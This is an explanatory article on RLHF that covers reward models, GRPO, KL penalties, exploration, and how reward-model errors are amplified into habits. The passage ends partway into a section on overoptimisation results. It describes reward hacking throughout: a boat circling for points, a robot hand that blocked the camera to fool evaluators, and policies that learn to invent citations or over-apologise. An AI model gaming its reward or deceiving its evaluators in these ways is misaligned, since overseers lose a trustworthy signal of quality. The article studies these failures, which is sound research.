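# Exploration driven by learned reward signals in RLHF-trained models

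## What are a learned reward and exploration in the training of a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one. Developers first train it to imitate text from the internet, then to imitate example answers to questions. During RLHF, which comes next, the model writes answers, a second network scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

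The second network, the reward model, learns to score answers from thousands of cases in which a person chose one answer over another. Its score is called a *learned* reward because it comes from these choices rather than from a written definition of a good answer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here, an action is a whole response.

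Exploration means trying options whose value is not yet known. In ordinary RLHF it happens by chance, because the policy samples its responses at random and occasionally produces an unusual one. If the reward model scores that response highly, training makes it more likely. This is how the policy gets better than the examples it started from, but training also reinforces responses that the reward model has overrated.

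The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the modern form of RLHF to 2017 experiments with agents playing Atari games, and its use on language models to 2019. The release of ChatGPT made RLHF widely known.

### From human choices to a score

The standard recipe for RLHF comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three stages. In the first, 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second, the contractors ranked alternative answers that the models had written to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the reward model on these rankings. The third stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no human labels,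 because the reward model scored the answers instead of the contractors. After all three stages, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

People are asked to choose between answers rather than write more examples for two reasons, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and qualities such as tone have no single correct example to imitate. They illustrate this with a pair from PRISM, a dataset of such choices. Someone asks who the South African president is, and one answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this holds as of the model's last update, and advises checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer, but the label records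 only that preference. The person may have chosen it for the correct name, the length or the careful tone, and separating these reasons requires many more such pairs.

To turn choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives a response. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for the first response gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%.

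Training works in the opposite direction, starting from the known choices and looking for scores that make them probable. For each pair, the algorithm computes a loss, $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the response the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 1.31 if the chosen response scores one point lower. The algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. The network is usually itself a language model, with the output layer that predicts words replaced by one that produces a single number.

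Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding five points to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and there is no built-in zero that separates good answers from bad ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that one should interpret a reward model only by how it ranks answers.

The learned reward is an estimate of what people want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which captures the quality the developers want, from the proxy reward, which is the score they have. The algorithm uses only the proxy because the true reward is unavailable.

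### From a score to a change in the policy

One round of the reinforcement learning goes like this:

1. The algorithm takes a prompt from a stored set.
2. The policy writes several responses, each one a fresh random draw. Each is a *rollout*.
3. The reward model gives each finished response one number.
4. The algorithm compares that number with what was to be expected for the prompt. The difference is the *advantage*.
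5. It changes the policy's parameters so that a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the larger the push.

Then the next prompts come up, and the changed policy does the writing.

There are several ways to settle what was "to be expected". InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which in language-model training usually has an additional network that predicts the score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without that network and compares the rollouts for one prompt with one another. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, name these two as the methods that dominate current training. In GRPO the advantage of a rollout is its score minus the group's average, divided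 by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how far the scores spread). Groups of four are enough to show how this behaves:

| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 2.02, 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 | 2.005 | 0.0087 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

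In the top row, one rollout succeeded. It scored 0.75 above the average, and $0.75/0.43$ is about 1.73. The other three scored 0.25 below the average, which gives about −0.58 each. The success therefore gets three times as strong a push as each failure, and a stronger push than it would get if two of the four had succeeded.

If all four rollouts get the same score, each score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from them, whether they were all excellent or all terrible. (In practice, the code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Learning depends on variation within the group, which comes from the policy's random draws.

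The row with 2.02 matters most for a learned reward. A correctness check produces many exact ties, but a reward model hardly ever does, and dividing by the standard deviation gives a gap of 0.02 points the same advantages as the gap between success and failure. If the gap is noise in the reward model, the policy is trained on that noise as strongly as on a real difference. Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. The advantages in the top row would then be 0.75 once and −0.25 three times. He also notes that a hard problem that only one rollout solves is valuable to learn from, and that it would count for less without the division.

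The reward model scores the finished response, and GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage. If a high-scoring response opens with a compliment to the user, the compliment gets the same credit as the sentence that answers the question. Over many prompts, this credit averages out for features unrelated to the score, but not for features that the reward model overrates.

Developers therefore put a price on change. The usual objective is

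$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, taken over prompts $x$ from the stored set $D$ and over responses $y$ that the policy writes. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's: for each response the policy writes, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and average. It is zero if the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets the price. If training has made a response ten times as likely as it used to be, the logarithm is about 2.3,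 and with $\beta$ at 0.1 that response loses 0.23 points of reward.

Liu and colleagues explain that without this KL penalty, the policy may drift far from where it started and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. The strength of this protection depends on $\beta$. The objective's exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one has a reward one point higher, so that about 73% of people would choose it. With $\beta$ at 1, the ideal policy gives that response 73% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it favours that response by about 22,000 to 1. A small $\beta$ can therefore turn a modest human preference into a near-certain choice, and it amplifies a modest error in the reward in the same way.

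### What the policy never writes

Everything above acts only on responses that the policy has written. A good response that the policy never writes gets no score, so training can't reinforce it directly. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) use the term "passive exploration" for sampling responses straight from the policy, with no mechanism that favours variety.

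Sampling a few responses can miss excellent ones that the policy rarely produces. If the policy gives such a response once in 10,000 draws, a group of four rollouts has a 0.04% chance of containing it, and a 50% chance of seeing it at least once takes nearly 7,000 draws. Long chains of reasoning make this worse. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being right, a 20-step chain is entirely right about 12% of the time, and a 50-step chain about 0.5% of the time.

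Xie and colleagues also prove a result about passive sampling in the online form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that uses the exact solution above to train the policy on human choices without a separate reward model. In a toy problem with two possible responses, they show that for some reference models there is a fixed chance that every policy stays at least an eighth of a point below the best achievable value for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. They chose the reference model to make the problem hard, so these figures don't predict what would happen with an ordinary one. But the underlying reason is general, because a small $\beta$ allows the policy to end up far from the reference model, and passive sampling may never take it there.

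Developers can make a model's responses more varied, usually by raising the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, while a low one concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting exploration as broad but undirected. More randomness produces more unusual responses of every kind, most of them worse.

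*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) sorts RLHF by when people compare responses, which affects whether they see the unusual ones the policy produces during training. In offline RLHF, people compare only responses from the starting model, and the developers then fit the reward model once and train the policy against it. In periodic RLHF, the developers stop at intervals to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses and refit the reward model. In online RLHF, they collect comparisons continually and adjust both networks slightly after each batch. InstructGPT was nearer the offline end. Ouyang and colleagues say that the cycle can repeat, but that most of their comparisons came from models at the imitation stage. So when the policy produced a new kind of response, the reward model was often scoring something unlike what the contractors had compared, and no person was there to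 correct the score.

Fresh comparisons help with that, but the search remains passive. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes standard online sampling as relying solely on the policy's inherent randomness. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes early online methods similarly and notes that most newer ones add an explicit bonus.

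### Rewards that come from a check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same loop as RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program. The program might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the policy's code against tests. Lambert and his colleagues coined the term in late 2024, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 made it popular. The score is often just 1 or 0, and a confident tone doesn't raise it. But the method needs tasks with checkable answers, and a test suite with gaps can still pass bad code. Exploration is mostly as passive as in RLHF. The KL penalty is less common than in RLHF, and Lambert observes that many RLVR projects switch it off. Some training uses both methods, as in the last stage of R1's, which combined verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. A given model therefore often can't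 be attributed to only one of them.

### Three meanings of "exploration driven by reward"

"Exploration driven by learned reward signals" can refer to search during training, a bonus that engineers add on purpose, or the behaviour of the finished model, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

Search during training, the loop described so far, can find overrated responses along with good ones. The best-known example predates RLHF for language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its reward was the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the route, though the researchers had assumed it would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more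 than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

That reward was hand-written, not learned from people's choices, so the case shows what search does with a flawed reward but not how often learned rewards have flaws. OpenAI suggested human feedback as a remedy, guessing that a very small amount might have stopped the circling. In the same post, it warned that a reward extrapolated by a neural network could have unnatural regions of high reward that match no real goal. An overrated response in RLHF is an example of such a region.

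A deliberate bonus is extra reward for new or uncertain responses, added to overcome passive exploration. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains that one common design overestimates the reward of uncertain responses so that the policy tries them. This can look just like an error in the reward model, since both raise the score of an unproven response. But engineers add the bonus to collect feedback on the response, which then corrects the estimate, while an accidental overestimate in a frozen reward model stays uncorrected.

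After training, the model's parameters stay fixed, and a deployed model normally answers without a reward model scoring it, though some systems use one to pick the best of several drafts. When a chatbot proposes an odd plan, or a coding agent looks through files it was not asked about, it is acting on probabilities learned in training. Comparisons with dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward, tend to confuse this behaviour with the training signal. Training may have given the model a general tendency to seek reward or novelty, or only habits that once scored well, and an exploratory act on its own does not show which.

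## How does an error in the reward model become a habit of the trained model?

The exact optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its score, so an overrated response gets too large a multiplier. In training, the policy moves towards this optimum only through the responses it samples.

### The score as a multiplier

For a single prompt $x$, define a policy $\pi^*$ by reweighting the reference model:

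$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the training objective turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

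$Z$ is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this result as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the starting belief and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. The same formula covers RLVR, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), which adds that algorithms such as PPO and GRPO only approximate this objective, so the formula gives the direction of training but not necessarily where a run stops.

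Now write the score as the true reward plus an error, $r = v + \varepsilon$. The exponential splits into two factors:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{v(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\varepsilon(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the last one as an extra tilt factor. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, this factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 55 at $\beta = 0.25$.

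Suppose 99.9% of the reference model's responses to a prompt are ordinary, with a true reward of 0 and a score of 0. The other 0.1% cite an invented study. They are worse, with a true reward of −1, but the reward model likes citations and gives them 3. The optimal policy then behaves as follows:

| Policy | Multiplier $e^{3/\beta}$ | Share of bad responses | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
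| Reference model | – | 0.1% | 0.003 | −0.001 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 20 | 2.0% | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 403 | 28.8% | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 162,755 | 99.4% | 2.98 | −0.99 |

With a correct score of −1, the bad responses would have become rarer instead, making up about one in 55,000 responses at $\beta = 0.25$.

The KL penalty doesn't prevent the policy from learning these flawed responses because it grows only logarithmically with a response's rarity. Making a one-in-a-thousand response certain incurs a penalty of $\beta \log 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. At $\beta = 0.25$ that is 1.7 points, less than the response's reward of 3. A one-in-a-billion response is a million times rarer, but its penalty is only three times as large, about $20.7\beta$. The one-in-a-thousand flaw makes up more than half of the policy's output once $\beta$ falls below about 0.43. For a one-in-a-billion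 flaw with the same score, the threshold is about 0.145.

### The flaws that a policy can reach

The formula covers every possible response, including those that no training run will ever sample, but only the flaws that the policy can reach matter in training. If the only flaw were one that the reference model produces once in a billion responses, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would produce it more than 99.9% of the time. But at the reference model's rate, a run of a million rollouts has only about a 0.1% chance of sampling it. The same run would sample a one-in-a-thousand flaw about 1,000 times.

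At first, about 0.4% of groups of four rollouts contain a response with an invented study. The reward model typically gives that response a 3 and the other three a 0, so the bad response gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone success among three failures. The update makes bad responses slightly more likely, so later groups contain them more often. Once they make up 10% of the output, 34% of groups contain at least one. Near 100%, most groups consist of four bad responses with equal scores, so every advantage is zero. The reward then provides no gradient away from the habit, and almost no ordinary responses remain for comparison.

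One overrated response can also lower the probability of a good one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asks for a brief and practical tip. The reward model gives 8 to a concise, useful response and 20 to a long one full of bold type and repeated buzzwords. The 20 raises the average for the group of four responses to 9. The long response therefore gets an advantage of +1.66, while the concise one falls below the average and gets −0.15, so training makes the concise response less likely.

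A reward model that favors a single wrong feature can ruin a training run. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept producing these responses, and the training collapsed.

Training changes which flaws in the reward model the trained model is likely to encounter. Suppose a flaw appears only when a response has two unusual features, each with a chance of about one in 32,000. The reference model produces the combination about once in a billion responses. If the reward model rewards the first feature by itself, training makes that feature common, and the combination then appears about once in 32,000 responses. Best-of-N lacks this effect because it samples N responses from an unchanged model and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model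 Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes best-of-N as a search very close to the initial policy. Its KL divergence from that policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is only about 10 at N = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The effect of wider search is easy to calculate for best-of-N. In the running example, best-of-N picks a bad response whenever the sample contains one, which happens 9.5% of the time at N = 100 and 40% at N = 512.

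To see the benefit of search as well, add a kind of response that really is excellent. It also makes up 0.1% of the reference model's output, and its true reward and its score are both 2. Best-of-N now picks an excellent response if the sample contains one and no bad response outranks it:

| N | Picks a bad response | Picks an excellent response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
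| 100 | 9.5% | 8.6% | 0.08 |
| 288 | 25% | 19% | 0.13 |
| 693 | 50% | 25% | 0.00 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 5% | −0.86 |

The average score rises with N throughout the table, but the average true reward rises only until N is about 288, falls back to zero by 693, and then turns negative. Search finds both kinds at the same rate, but the bad kind scores one point higher, so it is selected whenever both are present.

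A narrower search would avoid the reward model's error but would also miss the excellent responses. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) states that selecting responses by reward requires coverage, meaning that the reference model already gives high-reward responses a reasonable probability. Better coverage makes good responses easier to find, but improving it by making the policy more varied generally also increases coverage of responses that the reward model overrates.

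### Why the winner is usually overrated

The reward model's error on the invented-study responses is large and systematic. Even without this bias, selecting the highest-scoring responses would favour those whose scores are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*: someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

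If three options are all worth zero, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average, all of it error. That average rises to about 2.0 with 30 options and about 3.2 with 1,000. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest is more likely to be one whose error happened to be positive.

Real differences between the options reduce the effect. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction puts the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they lie three apart. (A simulation error had made the original figures too small, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54.) If most of a policy's responses have become similarly good late in training, the true differences within a group are small, and error accounts for more of the difference between scores.

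In RLHF, the error is also less random than in this example. A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so sampling the response again doesn't average out the error and instead gives training another chance to reinforce it.

By itself, however, the optimiser's curse makes improvement smaller than it looks and doesn't turn it into decline. Gao and colleagues give a formula for a score that is the true reward plus independent normal noise. If a response scores $s$ points above average, its expected true reward is above average by

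$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the true reward and the error vary equally, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better, and the other 2 points are error. A response that scores 6 points above average is on average 3 points better. Under these assumptions the true reward always rises with the score, so a fall in true reward needs some other cause. Gao and colleagues did observe falls, and they concluded that either their reward models' errors violated the assumptions or something else caused the falls.

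### Responses unlike those that people compared

One cause of error is that the reward model's accuracy depends on which responses it scores, and training moves the policy away from the kind of responses that people compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the mismatch between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the compared responses and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's responses.

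The gap can be large even if the reward model never changes. In the earlier example with two kinds of response, suppose the reward model's only mistake is to rank a response that invents a study above an ordinary one. When both responses in a pair come from the reference model, only 0.2% of pairs contain one of each kind, so the reward model's accuracy is 99.8%. On pairs from the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$, 41% contain one of each, and accuracy falls to 59%. At $\beta = 0.25$ it rises back to 98.8%, because both responses in nearly every pair invent studies. A developer who checked the rankings only at the start and end of training would see accuracy above 98% both times, even though the policy had gone from almost never inventing studies to almost always doing so.

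*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a correction that needs no new human labels. After every few policy updates, the developers refit the reward model, giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to write. This clearly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But the method can only reweight comparisons that exist. In the example, 10,000 comparisons from the reference model would include about 20 with an invented study, which it could give more weight, but almost certainly none with a one-in-a-billion flaw.

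A shift in the policy doesn't have to lead to exploitation. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, using a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer is right as the reward. The researchers checked the reward on all 25,600 answers of a run against an answer key that the judge didn't see. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. Answers grew longer without receiving higher rewards. This is good evidence that a reward can stay reliable on new answers. But 100 steps is a short run, and judging whether an answer is right is easier than modeling human taste.

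### A good average can hide a bad top

The usual checks on a reward model are averages. Accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks as people did. Calibration is how well its implied preferences match people's, so when the score difference implies a 73% preference for a response, about 73% of people should prefer it. A reward model can pass both checks even when its highest-scoring responses are bad. In the running example, the reward model overrates the reference model's responses by an average of 0.004 points, but it overrates the responses of the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.25$ by an average of nearly 4 points.

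Measures of uncertainty have the same weakness if they are accurate only on average. Pan and colleagues distinguish a guarantee over all responses from one for each response. An interval meant to contain the true reward 90% of the time could miss it for every response that cites an invented study and still contain it for 99.9% of all responses.

For best-of-N, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out exactly how much each part of the ranking matters. Let $u$ be a response's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at that rank. The average true reward of the response that best-of-N picks is

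$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The weight $N u^{N-1}$ is concentrated on the highest-reward responses. At N = 64, about half of it falls on the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that $V(N)$ can fall as N grows only if $Q$ itself decreases somewhere. They also show that a defect confined to the top fraction $\delta$ is nearly undetectable until N is around $1/\delta$. Best-of-N picks the one-in-a-thousand flaw 63% of the time when N is about 1,000, but a test with 32 samples per prompt provides little evidence of it.

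Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so stretching or compressing the scale can't correct its errors. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the scale, since halving every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling the penalty coefficient $\beta$.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why ranking the best responses correctly matters in reinforcement learning too. The analysis spreads the true reward evenly between 0 and 1 and reverses the reward model's ranking in one part of that range. A reward model that reverses the order within the best half of responses ranks 75% of pairs correctly, as does one that reverses it within the worst half. For any given $\beta$, training against either leads to the same KL divergence. As $\beta$ approaches zero, training against the first ends with responses of median quality, because those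 have the highest scores, while training against the second ends with the very best responses. The paper also finds that training against a reward model that ranks the top 10% of responses correctly but misgrades the rest soon gets close to the best achievable result as the KL divergence grows.

A reward model's accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how fast the policy will improve. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward much more slowly than training with a less accurate one, if the perfectly accurate model gives the policy's initial responses nearly identical scores.

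Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, the top eighth of responses by score were correct less often than the average response. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness under best-of-N peaked at N = 2 and had fallen about 6 percentage points by N = 32. With Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct about 17 percentage points less often than a program picked at random.

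The same data weaken the case against judging reward models by their average accuracy. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which combinations would go wrong almost as well as checking the top-scoring responses directly. A reward model that misjudges its top-scoring responses is often just a poor reward model overall. However, the test used only 32 responses per prompt, far fewer than a policy samples in training, so it could catch only fairly common flaws.

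### When large errors are not rare enough

How much a very high score is worth as evidence depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose half of the responses are right, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The reward model adds a random error that has nothing to do with which is which. The table shows the chance that a response with a given score is right, for three kinds of error:

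| Distribution of the error | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 51% |

A response that scores 10 has an error of 10 if it is wrong and 9 if it is right. With normal errors, an error of 10 is more than 10,000 times rarer than one of 9, so the response is almost certainly right. With Laplace errors, an error one point larger is always 2.7 times rarer, however high the score. With Student's t errors, 9 and 10 are nearly equally common, and the higher the score, the weaker the evidence that the response is right. Gui and colleagues prove the general result for true rewards with an upper limit. As N grows, the quality of the response chosen by best-of-N approaches the best possible under normal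 errors, levels off under Laplace errors, and returns to that of a random pick under Student's t errors.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the KL penalty helps with such errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with Student's t. Normal and Laplace distributions are light-tailed.

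Their main result concerns a reference model whose responses have heavy-tailed scores. For any average score one might name, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, there is a policy that exceeds that score and stays within that divergence. The proof builds one. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Take a policy that acts like the reference model, except that it produces responses with scores above $t$ with probability $10/t$. This raises the average score by about 10 points or more. The KL divergence is roughly

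$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{1/t^3} = \frac{10}{t}\log(10t^2)$$

which is 0.16 for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.0003 for $t$ of a million. The penalty all but vanishes, while the gain in score remains. If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, which is a light tail, the divergence would stay at about 10 however large $t$ became.

When the reward model's error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, a policy can raise its score without limit while diverging very little from the reference model. Its responses are then almost no better than the reference model's, because such a small divergence can't raise a light-tailed reward much. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

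They also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the scores have a continuous distribution, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero. In this case, errors make the responses worse than they would otherwise be, as in the optimiser's curse, but more optimisation still improves them.

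The unfavourable theorem proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. With $t = 1{,}000$ in the example above, the policy has to produce responses that the reference model writes once in a billion draws, so passive exploration would rarely find one. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to raise the score and the KL divergence together, in which case the true reward may rise too. They worry more about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed target, and they note that a reward with an upper limit rules out the catastrophe.

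To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points, which is very little for so much divergence. These two reward models therefore appear to be light-tailed. But the researchers sampled the scores rather than the errors, and they could not search all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible token sequences.

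Light tails also help only if the errors are independent of quality. In the example with the invented study, no score exceeds 3, so there is no heavy tail. The policy still goes wrong because the large errors all fall on the worse responses. Kwa and colleagues give a subtler case, in which the true reward is normally distributed and the reward model is right on average at every level of quality. Its errors are also normally distributed, but they occur only for responses of middling quality. The highest scores then go to middling responses with large errors in their favor, and under extreme selection the true reward falls back to the average. Gui and colleagues show that selecting by score can do worse than picking at random if the errors vary most for the worst responses. In one simulation where this happened, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

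Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones don't. They argue that under either explanation, the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF has worked as well as it has.

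## What has this done in experiments and in released models?

Researchers have known since at least 2017 that a policy can exploit a learned reward. Later experiments measured what happens as training continues. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in ChatGPT, one in which it mentioned goblins increasingly often and one in which it suddenly began flattering users.

### The robot hand (2017)

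In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand had to grasp objects while people judged its attempts from video. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, making it look as if it was grasping the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which gave RLHF its modern form, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips of the agents' behavior, each one or two seconds long. A reward model learned from their choices while the policy trained against it. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of practice.

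Christiano and colleagues report that collecting comparisons online, while the policy trained, prevented it from exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward. Online collection couldn't help with the hand, because the evaluators mistakenly believed it was grasping the object. More comparisons of the same kind of video would have repeated the error. The reward model could predict the evaluators' choices perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour.

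### How the true reward rises and then falls (2022)

Measuring how the true reward changes during training requires repeated judgments of the policy's responses, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, the "gold" model, as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

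With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Researchers call this later stage *overoptimisation*. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the gold score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's average score to zero. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

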